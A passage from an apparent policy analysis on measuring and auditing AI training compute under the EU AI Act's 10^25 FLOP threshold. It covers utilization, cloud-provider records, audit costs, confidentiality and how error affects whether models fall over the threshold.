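| Work | H100-hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.9 million | 40% | 5.5×10²⁴ |
| Generating private training data | 4.2 million | 10% | 1.5×10²⁴ |
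| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.9 million | 15% | 1.0×10²⁴ |
| Total under the EU guidelines | 9.9 million | 23% | 8.0×10²⁴ |

Generating the data used more chip-hours than pretraining but performed about a quarter as many operations. An analyst who knew only the total chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would estimate 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 77% too high and above the threshold, although the true figure is below it.

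Some error remains even with complete records. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The EU guidelines exclude this repeated work, although Casper and colleagues would include it. An auditor following the guidelines who read the number of operations from the chips could therefore report a third too much.

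Attention raises a similar problem. Counting it differently changed DeepSeek's utilization figure by 12%. An audit can therefore get within 5% only if the law or the auditor has first settled such questions. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute.

The records can also be incomplete. A developer may have deleted old logs, run some jobs on another company's chips, or labeled a training run as an experiment. An auditor who relies entirely on the developer's records may not notice these problems. A total from the cloud provider helps because the developer did not produce it.

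### What cloud providers can measure

Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so the companies that own the chips have records too. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could check what developers report. To bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. It also collects basic technical data on how the hardware is running.

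Heim and colleagues think providers could use this information to tell training from inference and to measure how much compute a job used, without looking at confidential material. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test.

In the example, the provider would know that the developer had used 9.9 million H100-hours, plus another 1.8 million if the abandoned run also achieved 40% utilization. But it might not know which model each job was for, or that one job produced training data for another. The first job counts under the EU guidelines because its data was used this way.

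Reinforcement learning may be especially hard to classify because much of it consists of the model generating text, which looks a lot like serving customers. In the example, a provider that classified this work as inference would leave out 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP. If it also omitted the synthetic data, it would report only the 5.5×10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining.

Developers can also divide their work among several providers, and then no single provider sees the whole project. Google trains its models on its own chips, so the provider's report and the developer's report would come from the same company. Applying the same rules to such internal use, as Heim and colleagues want, would produce a second record but not an independent one.

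A provider's figure is probably most useful as an upper bound. If a developer reports 8.0×10²⁴ FLOP but its providers' records allow for at most 5×10²⁴, either the report is wrong or the records omit a provider. If the records allow for much more than the developer reports, the auditor still needs the developer's logs to learn how the remaining chips were used.

### Costs and confidentiality

An audit of the example would probably be cheap compared with the training. At $2 per H100-hour, 9.9 million hours cost about $20 million, so even a $300,000 audit would add only 1.5%.

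Finding enough auditors may be harder. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. If each audit took two people three months, auditing 100 models would take 600 person-months. The whole unit has 432 person-months in a year, and it also has to evaluate what the models can do.

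Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for developers. Disclosing a FLOP total reveals fairly little, because many combinations of model size and data would produce the same total. But an auditor who checks the total sees the model's design, token count, training code and list of failed experiments, all of which competitors would want. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sharing such information with regulators creates a security risk.

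The auditor could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only the result. Heim and colleagues also see promise in "confidential computing", in which hardware would let a customer prove something about a job without revealing the rest, but say it needs more research. A regulator could keep the audited total secret and publish only a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would still help analysts fit trends.

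### When an audit changes the answer

The value of an audit depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If the error is lognormal, the probability that a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is:

probability = 1 − Φ(ln(10²⁵ / estimate) / σ), where σ = ln f / 1.645

As in the earlier formulas, f is the factor for the 90% interval and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. For an estimate of 8×10²⁴ FLOP that is accurate to within a factor of three, σ is 0.67 and the probability is 37%. The probability falls to 8% with a documented estimate accurate to within 30%, and to almost zero with an audit accurate to within 5%.

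Other estimates give different results:

| Estimate (FLOP) | Within a factor of 3 | Within 30% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁴ | 4% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 8×10²⁴ | 37% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 9.5×10²⁴ | 47% | 37% | 4% |
| 1.2×10²⁵ | 61% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 5×10²⁵ | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Coarse data are good enough for the first and last rows. Grok 4's estimate of about 5×10²⁶ FLOP is enough to show that it is over the EU threshold without an audit. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3's size and number of training tokens, which give an estimate of about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, safely under the threshold.

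GPT-4 is harder to classify. Epoch AI's estimate is twice the threshold, but it is graded "speculative", which allows an error of a factor of about 31. The probability that GPT-4 exceeds the threshold is therefore only 63%. A documented estimate from OpenAI would probably settle the question without an audit, unless it were close to 10²⁵.

Suppose that 100 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If outsiders know each model's compute to within a factor of three, the 90% interval includes the threshold for 48 of them. With documented estimates good to within 30%, the number falls to 11, and with audits it falls to 2. Most of the improvement comes from getting developers to report. A regulator could then audit only the 11 unclear cases, which would take 66 person-months instead of the 600 needed to audit all 100 models.

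That plan relies on developers reporting honestly. A developer that wanted to escape the rules would do better to report 5×10²⁴ FLOP than 9.5×10²⁴, because the lower figure would not trigger an audit. The regulator should therefore also audit a random sample of the other models. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that neither the American order nor the proposed AI Act had robust spot checks of this kind.

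Audits are also better than outside estimates for checking what a developer did, not just how much compute it used. An outside estimate cannot show whether a developer left out a run it should have counted or whether its synthetic data was private. It also cannot show whether a company used more than a third of the original compute to modify a model when the amount is close to that threshold.

### Does rapid growth make exact counting unnecessary?

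Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of measuring pretraining is "not critical" because training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error equals about two months of growth, and a threefold error equals nine and a half months. Such errors hardly matter for estimating roughly when the leading developers will pass a threshold.

They matter more for a single model, because the legal duties apply to each model and its pretraining is over by the time it is released. The largest known training run is already about 50 times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but companies further behind are now producing many models near it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

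A developer can also aim to stay just below the threshold. If several do, more models will be close to it than growth alone would produce.

The Commission could raise the threshold. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi found that it had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would free many smaller developers from the rules and create new borderline cases.

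The role of compute thresholds is a better reason than growth to tolerate some error. Heim and Koessler see a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should look at. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. A 10% error in the compute therefore need not determine how the law finally treats a model, although it does determine whether the developer or the Commission has to make the first argument.

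Neither reason helps much with the disagreement about what to count. In the example, the totals ran from 5.5×10²⁴ to 3.05×10²⁵ FLOP even with no measurement error. At fourfold growth a year, that difference equals about 15 months of growth, and a more accurate audit would not reduce it.
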